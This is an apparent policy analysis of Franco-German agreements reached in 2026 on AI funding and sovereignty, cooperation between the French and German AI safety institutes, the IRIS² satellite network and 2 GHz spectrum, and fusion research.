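The Tech Sovereignty Package is the Commission's set of proposals on chips, cloud services and AI. France and Germany had agreed on a joint position before Brühl and promised to join forces "for the upcoming negotiations at EU level". The other member states and the European Parliament will also decide on the laws, so the joint position does not settle the outcome, but a proposal that both countries oppose would have little chance of passing.

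France has long argued for a European preference, under which public buyers would favour European suppliers, and for strict rules to protect sensitive data from foreign law. Germany has been more hesitant. Much of its industry and administration uses American software, and its exporters have more to lose if trading partners respond with their own restrictions.

The common definition of digital sovereignty is compatible with both views, since it combines independent action with open markets. The difficult question is which companies count as European. After the Berlin summit, a Franco-German task force began work on a definition of a European digital service and on indicators of sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*. A note from the Council of the EU (2025) also records the plan for a task force. A definition based on where a company has its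 headquarters would exclude American cloud providers, while one based on where data is stored and who can access it might allow an American provider to qualify by setting up a separate European subsidiary.

German industry tends to define sovereignty in terms of choice. Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital association Bitkom, told DW that a country is sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide for itself where to buy the rest. Under this definition, a country can buy American chips and still be sovereign as long as it has a real alternative. Europe has no alternative of its own for the most advanced AI chips.

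The two governments' decisions in 2026 show the same difference in emphasis, although they are too few to prove much. In France, Lecornu explained the intelligence agency's switch from Palantir to the French company ChapsVision by saying, "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners". In October the German government announced a cooperation with Nvidia to bring more of the American company's chips to Germany. Five AI researchers who commented on the plan beforehand for the Science Media Center, a German service for journalists, considered it sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*).

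### National and joint money

Most of the public money for AI that the two governments announced around the time of the Brühl council is national. Lecornu's plan provides €655 million up to 2030 for infrastructure, computing capacity, research and industry. That is less than €150 million a year if France spreads it over about four and a half years. The plan is separate from the Franco-German agreements, although it serves some of the same aims.

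Next Frontier AI, a programme run by the German innovation agency SPRIND, is even easier to confuse with the joint initiative because of its name. It has €125 million in German funding and is open to teams from across Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND also has a different kind of laboratory in mind. Its *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) describes frontier laboratories as commercial companies with a clear focus on the market, whereas the European Future AI Initiative is a non-profit.

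| Funding | Who decided on it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| French AI plan to 2030 | France | €655 million |
| Next Frontier AI | Germany, through SPRIND | €125 million |
| Nvidia cooperation | Germany, with Nvidia | Reportedly in the hundreds of millions of euros |
| Joint AI research calls of 2020 and 2022 | France and Germany | About €25 million |
| European Future AI Initiative | Seven states, the Commission and private partners | More than €1 billion at the start; private partners pledged €800 million |
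| AI gigafactories | EU | €10 billion offered in public money |

Of these, only the old research calls are purely Franco-German. The European Future AI Initiative grew out of Franco-German work, but private companies and five other countries now share the cost. The €12 billion of investment that accompanied the Berlin summit does not belong in the table because it consisted of promises by private companies.

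### Whether Europe can catch up

No European company makes one of the leading general-purpose models. Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU but "hasn't kept pace" with American companies such as OpenAI or Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, as McNeil wrote in July 2026. In October the Science Media Center's summary of the researchers' statements again placed Europe behind the United States and China. The Commission wrote in its June report that European businesses and authorities "will continue to rely on US AI providers", and listed American companies as the EU's five largest cloud providers.

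Limited funding is the simplest reason to doubt that the joint plans can change this. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-invented the transformer design behind today's language models, wants to build a European AI and estimates that it would cost €50 billion, mainly for data centres that are available quickly (*KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026)). That is up to 50 times the initial funding of the European Future AI Initiative. Uszkoreit is looking for investors and so has a reason to name a large sum, but even a tenth of it would be several times what the seven countries and their partners have raised.

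The cost of developing frontier models is also rising, by a factor of 3.5 a year according to CFG, which cites an estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train them from 2027, when the new laboratory should open. If that rate held, a model in the fifth year of the private pledge would cost about 150 times as much as one in the first. The pledge averages €160 million a year. Cost growth may well slow, but even at half that rate a fixed budget would soon be too small.

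The optimists mostly have a different goal. Lennart Kuhn of DFKI told DW that a European provider can gain an advantage in data sovereignty, regulatory compliance, transparency and control over infrastructure, and that the key question is not whether Mistral can overtake the United States in the short term. Glauner and colleagues likewise saw Europe's best chances in specific applications. A hospital or a car manufacturer may prefer a somewhat weaker model that it can run on its own computers and adapt to its own data. The commitments on industrial AI and public administration suit this strategy and do not need €50 billion.

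The new laboratory and SPRIND are also both betting that the next important advance will come from a different method, so that Europe need not repeat the more expensive work American companies have already done. This could work, and it is probably the best argument for a research laboratory of this size. But the large companies can study new methods too, and they can scale up a proven method faster, which open publication would help them do.

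Others agree that current funding is too small and want to increase it. In September, a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). The group warned that the EU could become "irrevocably" dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals (trend.at (2026), in *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*). In November, 59 technology leaders, including the heads of ElevenLabs and DeepL and the researcher Yann LeCun, asked for a dedicated AI budget in the EU's spending plan for 2028 to 2034 (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*). They also want a "28th regime", a single set of company rules that start-ups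 could use across the EU.

France and Germany already support the second request. In Brühl they called the adoption of the 28th regime by the end of 2026 "key". They were vaguer on the budget, and their text on the EU's next spending plan stresses stable national contributions, which makes a large new fund harder to finance. The July 2026 commitments could well give Europe better industrial software and a good research laboratory, but they are far too small to replace the American models whose sudden loss in June made the subject urgent.

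## Cooperation between the French and German AI safety institutes

As long as Europe relies on American AI models, its governments need their own way to judge what these models can do and what harm they could cause. France and Germany have each set up an AI safety institute for this purpose. In July 2026 they agreed that the institutes would work together, although the German one was still very new.

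### What the governments agreed

The Brühl declaration has three sentences on AI safety, which include no date, joint project or number. The governments announce "future collaboration" between INESIA, the French institute, "and its German counterpart". The institutes will "share best practices and build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise". The governments also promise to deepen their institutional cooperation and "contribute to European efforts in this field".

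The separate agreement of the same day covers DE-AISI, the German institute, by name and also involves ministries. These include the German digital ministry, according to Telecompaper, and very probably the German interior ministry, because the two set up DE-AISI together. On the French side, the obvious partners are the two government offices that steer INESIA. According to MLex's summary, the partnership is meant to complement existing EU and UN frameworks, and projects are already in preparation to give the two countries a shared voice in the global AI market. That last aim has more to do with industrial policy than with testing models for dangerous abilities.

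Germany has a similar agreement with the United Kingdom. It covers research, testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. The Brühl passage does not mention testing, the main thing such institutes do.

### INESIA

The French government inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before the international AI summit in Paris. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), its purpose was to bring together existing national bodies. The government did not create a new legal entity for it.

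INESIA has four members. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, and Inria is DFKI's partner in the planned joint research centre. PEReN is a state unit that provides technical expertise for digital regulation. LNE, the national testing and measurement laboratory, probably has the longest practical record of the four, as it reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise jointly steer the institute. It is unclear how many people the members assign to INESIA or what they spend on it.

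On 7 December 2026 INESIA held a conference on its work, which ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes. Its researchers test models in four areas:

- how far a model can contribute to a cyberattack
- the risks of AI agents
- how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry a model gives away
- which positions a model takes on contested stories in public debate

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the first of these the same day. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes the institute's December publications as its first, and as France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety while it remains far behind the United States and China in building models. Germany could plausibly have the same motive, since good testing costs much less than building a frontier model.

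### DE-AISI

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to establish DE-AISI on 8 June 2026, 39 days before the Brühl meeting. In Seoul in May 2024, Germany had endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes. The new institute would analyse the capabilities and risks of modern models and develop shared standards with partners abroad, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. It would also examine laws for crises, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

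*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), published by LawAI, gives the most detailed account of DE-AISI's design. The institute began as a "virtual" one, with a core team from two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety. A ministry spokesperson said in early August that this team was already working. The institute officially launched in Berlin on 31 August, six weeks after the governments signed the agreement with France. This timing probably explains why the declaration refers only to a "counterpart" and to "future" collaboration.

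At that point, the government had not decided DE-AISI's permanent legal form or its location after the first phase. Pralle and colleagues favour a state-owned limited company like SPRIND, because ordinary public-sector pay would make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want. For the budget, they cite only proposals, which range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. The British institute, the model for DE-AISI, has £66 million a year.

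The German institute's location could slightly affect cooperation with France. Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, which is on the French border and has a large DFKI centre and branch offices of both authorities. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will mainly advise the federal government, sometimes on classified matters.

### What two institutes can do together

To evaluate a model's hacking ability, for example, testers give it a series of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and using it to break in. They provide the tools an attacker would have, run each task several times because the results vary, and count how often the model succeeds. Small choices, such as which instructions the model gets, can determine whether it succeeds, so a second team that repeats the test can show whether the first result was reliable. Two institutes can also divide up the work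 of writing new tasks, which takes expert time.

France has already taken part in a joint evaluation. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a test of two open-weight models (models anyone can download) with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Both human reviewers and a language model graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the language model's grades did not always match the human reviewers'.

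The test covered ten languages, including French but not German. A German version would be a cheap first project for INESIA and DE-AISI and would not need any company's permission.

The institutes could also usefully share "best practices" for testing models safely. Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards and give it tools and internet access to find abilities that ordinary tests miss. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* warns that such a test can have real-world effects. A new institute would benefit from learning how others contain their tests before it starts its own.

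The members have also worked together before. ANSSI and the BSI published joint recommendations on AI coding assistants in 2024. Germany and other countries also co-signed ANSSI's guidance on securing AI systems, which Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* summarises. Both documents advise users of AI, and such advice is easier to agree on than a verdict on a particular company's model.

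### What the agreement leaves out

Neither the Brühl passage nor the press summaries of the separate agreement mention access to models before release, a power to require tests, or a budget. The omission of a power to require tests is unsurprising, since imposing duties on AI companies would take a law rather than a joint statement by two governments.

The lack of access before release is the more serious problem. Once a model is public, an institute can still test it, but criminals and hostile states can use it too. The British institute is well known for its pre-release tests of Anthropic's models, which depend on developers' cooperation. Pralle and colleagues cite recent reporting that even the British institute can have difficulty getting access. A French or German institute has less to offer an American company in return, at least until it builds comparable expertise.

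The American export order of June 2026 also showed how easily evaluators can lose access to models. While Anthropic had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off, European evaluators could not have tested either through its public service. Franco-German cooperation does not prevent such losses, although the two governments might have more influence in Washington if they asked for access together.

Sharing confidential results could also be difficult. The German government describes DE-AISI as purely non-regulatory, so that companies can show it unreleased models without fear of enforcement. But BNetzA, which supplies part of the core team, is also Germany's central authority for enforcing the EU's AI Act. Companies might worry that BNetzA would use information they shared voluntarily to ask the European Commission to act against them. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that DE-AISI give the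 two authorities only general findings that do not identify a developer.

The same problem could arise between the two countries. One of INESIA's tasks is to help apply regulation, including the AI Act, so a company that trusts DE-AISI with an unreleased model may not want the results shared with INESIA. The institutes will need a rule on sharing such results before they exchange anything more sensitive than methods.

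### The EU AI Office and the international network

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the two institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to check whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, 16 days after the Brühl meeting.

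| | INESIA | DE-AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2025 | Decision in June 2026, official launch in August | 2024 |
| Legal form | Group of existing public bodies | Virtual institute; permanent form undecided in August 2026 | Part of the European Commission |
| Main role | Tests models and supports regulation | Tests models and advises the German government | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act |
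| Can require access to a model | No | No | Yes, through the Commission's powers |

National institutes still have a role alongside these powers. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, whereas national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A government may want to know whether a model could help someone attack its power grid, regardless of whether the model complies with EU law. National institutes can also study specialised systems that the Act's rules for general-purpose models may not cover. Pralle and colleagues give the example of models trained on genomes, which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

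"European efforts" in the Brühl passage could therefore mean giving the AI Office tests and expertise. Bitkom (2026) proposed close coordination of this kind with the AI Office and with institutes in other countries. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which could bring some national expertise to the Office.

The international network of AI safety institutes more closely resembles the Franco-German agreement. It has run joint tests and worked on common methods since 2024, but it cannot make a company take part. France was a founding member, and Germany intends DE-AISI to join. The agreement with France is partly a way for Germany to enter the network. Until DE-AISI has built its own capacity, Germany will depend heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share, so it probably has more to gain from the exchange than France does.

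### Joint work by December 2026

DE-AISI was already in contact with its French and British counterparts and with the AI Office in early August, according to the ministry spokesperson. The French and German institutes do not appear to have published a joint evaluation or report by early December. ANSSI's account of the December conference does not mention Germany, and only French bodies wrote the technical report on cybersecurity. INESIA's plans for 2027 include closer technical cooperation with the institutes in the international network, but no specific German project.

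Meanwhile, France pursued AI safety through diplomacy. On 9 November the presidency published a call for safe and secure AI, the *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026), which argues that frontier models transcend national borders. That is a good reason for institutes to cooperate, but the call did not result from the Brühl agreement and was a separate initiative.

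Four and a half months is a short time for a new institute, so the lack of a publication is weak evidence of whether the cooperation will work. A joint test in 2027, with published methods and results, would be much better evidence than another statement.

### Safety under "society", industry under "competitiveness"

The governments put AI safety in the declaration's third chapter, on strengthening society, just before passages on protecting children online and on digital violence against women. The first chapter, on competitiveness, covers industrial AI, data centres and the European Frontier AI initiative. The drafters evidently chose to present safety as protection for citizens and the rest of AI policy as a matter of economic strength.

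This does not show that they consider safety less important, or that different officials handle it. The German digital ministry works on both. The chapter heading also does not describe the institutes well, since a national security council founded one and a defence and security secretariat helps to steer the other. The third chapter is rather mixed, and also covers border controls and police cooperation.

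In the competitiveness chapter, the governments do not ask the planned frontier AI laboratory, or any company in the industrial projects, to have its models tested by France's INESIA or Germany's DE-AISI. The pledge on military AI in the Nörvenich declaration has no safety terms either. The two governments could add a testing requirement to the laboratory's founding documents without the consent of an American company.

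## Commitments on space and the IRIS² satellite network

The two governments were more specific about space than about AI safety, partly because IRIS² already had an operator, a design and a budget. In the Brühl declaration, the Franco-German Ministerial Council set out four principles for the network and asked for a share of a radio band that satellites can use to reach ordinary phones. In the Nörvenich declaration, issued the same day, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council allowed for a German military network that could compete with IRIS².

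### What IRIS² is

IRIS² (Infrastructure for Resilience, Interconnectivity and Security by Satellite) would give European governments, armed forces and emergency services secure communications, and its operators could also sell broadband to private customers. The current plan has 348 satellites, 330 in low Earth orbit and 18 in medium Earth orbit. Signals reach a low satellite with little delay, but each satellite covers a small area and moves quickly across the sky, so the network needs many of them and has to hand users over from one to the next. Satellites in medium orbit cover much more ground, but with a longer delay.

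SpaceRISE, a consortium of the satellite operators SES of Luxembourg, Eutelsat of France and Hispasat of Spain, will build and run the network. The European Commission signed a 12-year contract with the consortium in December 2024. SES will deploy the 18 medium-orbit satellites and set up the government control centres, according to the Commission's press release *Commission accelerates IRIS² deployment with enhanced security and expanded satellites network*.

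Europeans can already buy satellite internet from Starlink, which the American company SpaceX runs with thousands of satellites. IRIS² will be smaller. Diris (2025), in *IRIS2*, explains from the point of view of France's coordinator for the programme that Europe wants to avoid relying on foreign providers for its strategic and governmental needs. The same argument applies to AI models after the American export order of June 2026.

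On 7 August, three weeks after the Brühl meeting, the Commission and SpaceRISE signed an agreement that added 66 satellites for defence, security and emergency services to the plan, as ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026) describes. This raises secure government capacity within the EU by 60%. The first launches should take place by 2029, with services starting gradually from that year. In early 2025, Diris had expected deployment in 2030.

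The network also became more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites* puts the total cost at €15.6 billion. *Созвездие IRIS2 переходит в фазу строительства* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports an increase of almost 50%, which implies an earlier budget of roughly €10.5 billion.

### What the four principles settle

The first principle is the "timely provision of services", but the governments did not say what should happen if IRIS² is late. The German armed forces want to start deploying their own satellites in 2029 and insist that they cannot wait, so every delay to IRIS² would strengthen the case for a separate German network.

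The governments also want the programme to consider "distinct user groups", whose needs differ in bandwidth, delay, security and quality of service. This principle is probably the most useful one for Germany, because the government can support IRIS² and still justify a military network if an army needs something quite different from a civil protection agency. The 66 extra satellites partly meet defence users' needs by giving them more capacity inside IRIS².

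A "commercial approach" is meant to encourage private investment and competition. It rules out a network that serves only governments, but leaves open whether governments or commercial customers get priority when both want the same capacity. It is also unclear whether "competition" means only that manufacturers compete for IRIS² contracts, or that governments should buy from rival networks too.

The last principle makes public-private partnerships the core of the programme, so that the public sector can draw on private money and innovation. It does not settle who pays when costs rise. In August, the public sector was set to cover most of the increase, through the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 and contributions from individual countries. According to ESA, Poland had committed €656 million and Hungary €500 million, and Spain had announced between €1.6 billion and €2 billion. France and Germany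 were not among the named contributors, although both pay into the EU budget and other countries were still discussing contributions.

The principles are very unlikely to have shaped the August agreement, because the Commission and SpaceRISE had been negotiating since January and finished 20 days after the Brühl meeting. They are more interesting as a sign of what Germany was willing to endorse.

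### Germany's own constellation

Germany is planning SatcomBw-4, a multi-billion-euro military communications constellation. Space Intel Report's *French-German ministers meeting lauds IRIS2 as Europe's digital backbone* presents Germany's warm endorsement of IRIS² in Brühl as surprising, given the German government's "well-known and long-standing" scepticism about the network. The two cabinets called IRIS² the "data backbone" of a future European system, but Germany gave up none of its own plans.

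France and Germany also differ in their funding for IRIS². At a meeting of the European Space Agency in late 2025, France committed €360 million to the agency's IRIS² programme and Germany committed about €143 million, which was less than Spain did, according to Kratos' *At ESA ministerial conference, a possible German competitor to Europe's IRIS2*. When a journalist asked about the German plans, the French research and space minister, Philippe Baptiste, replied that IRIS² was "THE European connectivity project in low orbit".

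In the Nörvenich declaration, the two governments describe IRIS² as "promoted by France", although it is an EU programme that Germany helps to fund. They promise to explore how it could work with Germany's constellation "while protecting national sovereignty and services", so each country would keep control of its own system.

The simplest form of interoperability would be terminals that connect to either network, so that soldiers still have a link if one fails. Passing data directly between the two networks' satellites would be harder, because the manufacturers would have to agree on radio or laser links and on encryption. Such choices are much cheaper to make before anyone builds the satellites. Germany expected to award its contracts in 2026, so the two governments had little time to explore the options. It is unclear whether Germany had signed the contracts by early December.

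Compatible terminals for French and German officers would be a real gain, but two networks cost more than one, and they will compete for launches and government customers. The July texts postpone that argument.

### The working group

A high-level working group on outer space is supposed to pursue the four principles. France and Germany had "convened" it by the time of the Brühl meeting, but did not publish its members, timetable or full mandate. Dorothee Bär and Baptiste are the obvious ministers to oversee it, since both are responsible for space. The defence ministries would also have to take part if the group is to deal with SatcomBw-4.

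According to the German government, the two countries agreed to coordinate closely on satellite frequencies and IRIS², which suggests that the group will mainly discuss these topics. No account of a meeting or a result had been published by early December. The group's task is less demanding than preparing the roadmap promised in Toulon, because a government can "pursue" a principle indefinitely.

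### How satellites reach ordinary phones

The three non-papers on radio frequencies deal with a technical question that has become a dispute between Europe and the United States.

Older satellite phone services need special equipment. In newer direct-to-device (D2D) services, a satellite connects to an unmodified phone, much as a mobile mast would. The phone must support the satellite's frequency, and the satellite must not interfere with masts on the ground. A satellite company can borrow frequencies from a mobile operator, but it must then avoid interfering with networks in neighbouring countries. A band reserved for satellites makes a Europe-wide service much easier to provide.

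The EU has such a band at around 2 GHz. Phones send signals up to the satellite between 1,980 and 2,010 MHz and receive them between 2,170 and 2,200 MHz. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives three reasons why this band suits D2D:

- Countries around the world have set aside the same frequencies for satellite services.
- Ordinary mobile networks use the neighbouring frequencies, so chipmakers can add the band fairly easily.
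- The band is wide enough for broadband as well as calls and text messages.

Spectrum in the band is still scarce. An EU advisory group on radio spectrum concluded that a broadband direct-to-device (D2D) service needs at least 10 MHz in each direction. The band has 30 MHz each way, enough for at most three such services.

Two American companies, EchoStar and Viasat, hold the rights to the whole band. In 2009 the Commission selected Inmarsat and Solaris, which each got half. EchoStar bought Solaris in 2014 and Viasat bought Inmarsat in 2023, according to Cullen International's *Insights into the proposed EU framework for mobile satellite services* (2026). They use the band mainly for internet on aircraft and for simple connected devices such as sensors. Their rights expire in May 2027.

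### Who could bid for the band

Spain, with French support, raised the future of the band with other EU ministers in April 2026, according to La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office. On 27 May the Commission proposed to divide the band into six blocks of 5 MHz in each direction and to choose the new users itself. One EU licence would replace separate procedures in 27 countries.

| Part of the band | Blocks | Who could get it |
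|---|---|---|
| Secure government services | 2 | Only providers under EU ownership or control |
| Commercial services, new entrants | 2 | EU-owned or EU-controlled newcomers have priority |
| Other commercial services | 2 | Companies from any country, under conditions |

All bidders would have to route their traffic through EU territory and be free of obligations that give foreign authorities access to the data. They would also have to manufacture satellites in the EU, according to Inside Global Tech's *A single EU authorisation for satellite spectrum* (2026). The Commission would judge bids mainly on quality, innovation and their effect on competition, and less on price. The rights would last 20 years.

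Seven weeks later in Brühl, France and Germany called it "essential" to secure an adequate portion for IRIS², and wanted the law to make this clear. The Commission's proposal already met most of this demand, since it would integrate the secure government system with IRIS². But it did not give IRIS² the two blocks outright. A company would have to apply for them and prove that it could provide the service. If no applicant was good enough, the Commission could leave the blocks unassigned and try again.

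The reservation excludes Starlink and every other foreign-controlled operator from a third of the band. A successful European bidder would have to give government traffic priority but could sell any spare capacity. It would also need satellites with antennas suited to the band, and it is unclear how many of the 348 planned satellites will carry the necessary equipment.

The two governments also asked for wholesale access, which would require a company with rights to the band to sell capacity to others. A mobile operator without satellites could then buy capacity and offer satellite calls to its own customers. Without wholesale access, the winning bidders could keep the service from rival phone companies. The likely bidders include SatCo, a joint venture that the American company AST SpaceMobile and Vodafone founded to compete for the band (Critical Communications Review, 2026). *European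 MNOs Team Up for MSS D2D Spectrum in Europe* (Jewett, 2026) reports that four of Europe's largest mobile operators are also working on a joint plan.

The obligation makes a licence less valuable to the winner, because bidders would pay partly for exclusivity. France and Germany softened it by asking for conditions that are "objectively justified" and "proportionate", which a licence holder could cite to resist demanding terms. The Commission had already proposed something similar for commercial services, so the two countries were supporting an existing idea.

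BTW Media interprets the Franco-German position as a bargain in which Europe reserves spectrum for itself and opens the market in return. That fits the governments' definition of digital sovereignty. But wholesale access mostly helps companies that want to buy capacity, and does little for an American operator that wants to use the band with its own satellites.

### American opposition and the December decision

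The United States objected strongly. Brendan Carr of the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, warned that favouring EU companies could cause reciprocal problems for foreign operators in the United States (Forrester, *Starlink not favoured for Europe?*, 2026). In October the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, told the Financial Times that the consequences for European companies could be "very devastating" (VPNLab.io, *US threatens EU over plan to limit Starlink spectrum*, 2026).

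The member states' telecoms ministers went ahead anyway, agreeing on 1 December on a position that keeps two thirds of the band for EU operators (Maci, 2026, *Frequenze satellitari, scatto Ue sulla sovranità*). One third of the band would go to IRIS², according to the Lithuanian press release *Europos ministrų ambicija* (ELTA). France and Germany seem to have got what they asked for on this point, but it is hard to say how much credit they deserve, because the Commission's proposal already pointed in the same direction and Spain had pushed for it first.

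The decision is not yet law. The ministers still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the Commission could award licences in early 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU members confirm plan to reserve 2 GHz spectrum for local players*. The schedule is tight because the existing rights expire in May.

The EU has not yet decided how long Viasat and EchoStar can keep using the 2 GHz band. The Commission and Parliament favour a two-year extension. *Who Can Win Europe's 2 GHz Satellite Spectrum After May 2027?* (Canales, 2026) reports that a draft the member states discussed in November would allow three years, but only for kinds of service that the companies have offered for at least five years. Canales used to work at Viasat. A three-year extension could keep the American companies in the band until May 2030, after the first IRIS² launches.

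### The ITU and the Paris summit

Governments also need to coordinate frequencies beyond Europe, since a satellite passes over many countries. They do this through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, where they agree on which bands to use for which kinds of service. When a company plans a satellite network, a government registers the network's frequencies and orbits with the ITU and coordinates with countries whose networks could suffer interference.

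In the Brühl declaration, France and Germany call this system the "suitable and valid basis for all nations". The two countries have a practical interest in supporting the UN agency, because IRIS² will arrive years after Starlink. Without common rules, the companies that launched first and the countries that license them would have a large advantage.

The ITU does not decide which companies may serve customers in each country, so France and Germany can support its global role while wanting to keep American operators out of part of the European market. They also want more uniform EU rules for satellites, as long as member states keep their powers over security and defence. That condition could cause trouble later, because a single EU licence takes some control over frequencies away from national authorities.

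The governments promised to support the ITU at the International Space Summit in Paris on 9 and 10 September 2026. It is unclear what the summit agreed on this subject. The best-documented results are industrial contracts. The Belgian manufacturer Aerospacelab won a €2.4 billion order for 264 low-orbit IRIS² satellites, about €9 million each, according to Großwald's *IRIS² Low-Orbit Segment Goes to Contract* (2026). Airbus signed a contract to deliver the first 66 military satellites in 2029. The two orders cover all 330 satellites planned for low orbit. The orders are part of the EU programme and would very probably have been placed without the Brühl meeting.

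### Early warning, reconnaissance and launchers

The military space projects in the Nörvenich declaration mostly continue existing work. JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout) is a Franco-German plan to detect missile launches, for which Europe now relies heavily on the United States. Satellites would spot the heat of a rocket engine, radars on the surface would follow the missile, and a command system would combine the data and raise the alarm. The two countries will continue all three parts and admit further partners "in a deliberate approach", which suggests they do not plan to share control quickly.

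France and Germany will also "continue and intensify" their work on the next generation of reconnaissance satellites, whose images are one of the inputs for military software. Their strengths complement each other because France has concentrated on optical satellites, which take detailed pictures in daylight and clear weather, and Germany on radar satellites, which can take images at night and through cloud.

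Two other promises are vaguer. In Brühl the governments reported that they had begun joint work on "critical space technologies", without naming any. In Nörvenich they agreed to look at cooperation on "active defence capabilities" in space, which could cover anything from satellites that dodge an attacker to weapons that disable the attacker.

The most urgent problem is launching the satellites. The two countries will "intensify efforts" to launch military satellites on Ariane 6, Europe's large rocket, and on other European launchers. Space Intel Report points out that they did not mention coordinating advance orders. ArianeGroup, the parent company of the rocket's operator, has said it cannot commit to building rockets without a customer. Deployment of both IRIS² and SatcomBw-4 is planned to begin in 2029, and there is considerable doubt that enough rockets will be available then.

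If the German armed forces refuse to wait, the obvious alternative is SpaceX, which launched Germany's current radar reconnaissance satellites. Germany would then depend on SpaceX, which owns Starlink, to launch a network meant to make Germany more independent. A joint order for rockets would reduce that risk more than any of the four principles, but it would require both governments to commit money years in advance.

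## Commitments on fusion research and breakthrough innovation

In Brühl, France and Germany signed a declaration of intent on fusion research. Fusion needs public money even further in advance than rockets do, because nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. The two countries also agreed to hold joint competitions for breakthrough innovations, which SPRIND would run with a French agency that did not yet exist.

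### How fusion works

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Today's nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy nuclei. Most fusion plant designs would use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into helium and a fast neutron. The neutron carries about 80% of the energy and would heat the wall around the fuel. The plant would turn this heat into electricity.

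Because nuclei repel each other, the fuel has to reach more than 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and no solid container can hold it. In magnetic confinement, strong magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. In laser fusion, lasers compress a small fuel pellet so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart. A power plant would have to repeat this several times a second.

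Most magnetic fusion machines are tokamaks or stellarators. A tokamak creates part of its magnetic field by driving a current through a ring of plasma, so it is hard to run continuously. A stellarator creates the whole field with twisted coils outside the plasma. These coils are harder to build, but the machine can in principle run without interruption.

Germany has Wendelstein 7-X in Greifswald, the world's leading stellarator, and several fusion start-ups. Proxima Fusion is working on stellarators, while Focused Energy and Marvel Fusion use lasers. France hosts ITER, the international tokamak under construction in Provence. WEST, a smaller French tokamak next to it, sustained a plasma for 22 minutes in February 2025. Wendelstein 7-X and WEST are both designed for long-lasting plasmas, so researchers in the two countries can compare results.

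### How far away a power plant is

In October 2025 six German states agreed to work together on fusion. Their agreement, the Fusionsforschungsallianz, lists the main unsolved problems. Magnetic machines need stronger coils and a stable plasma. Laser fusion needs cheap, precise pellets and efficient lasers that can fire frequently over long periods. Laser fusion has to become much more efficient. In December 2022 the best-known laser experiment, at the American National Ignition Facility, produced about 3 megajoules of fusion energy from 2 megajoules of laser light, but its lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid.

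With both methods, a plant would have to make its own tritium, which hardly occurs in nature, and its wall would have to withstand years of heat and radiation. The six states have a reason to sound hopeful because they want money for their own research sites, but they still write that basic scientific questions remain open.

The states also support a new stellarator in Bavaria, about as large as Wendelstein 7-X but with a magnetic field four times as strong. They expect it to produce 300 times as much fusion energy for the same heating power. Fusion power rises roughly with the fourth power of the field if the plasma pressure rises in proportion to the magnetic pressure, so the stronger field alone would give a factor of 256. The states also count on a better-optimised design. The machine is meant to show that a stellarator plasma can release more energy than it takes in, though this result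 would still be well short of a working power plant.

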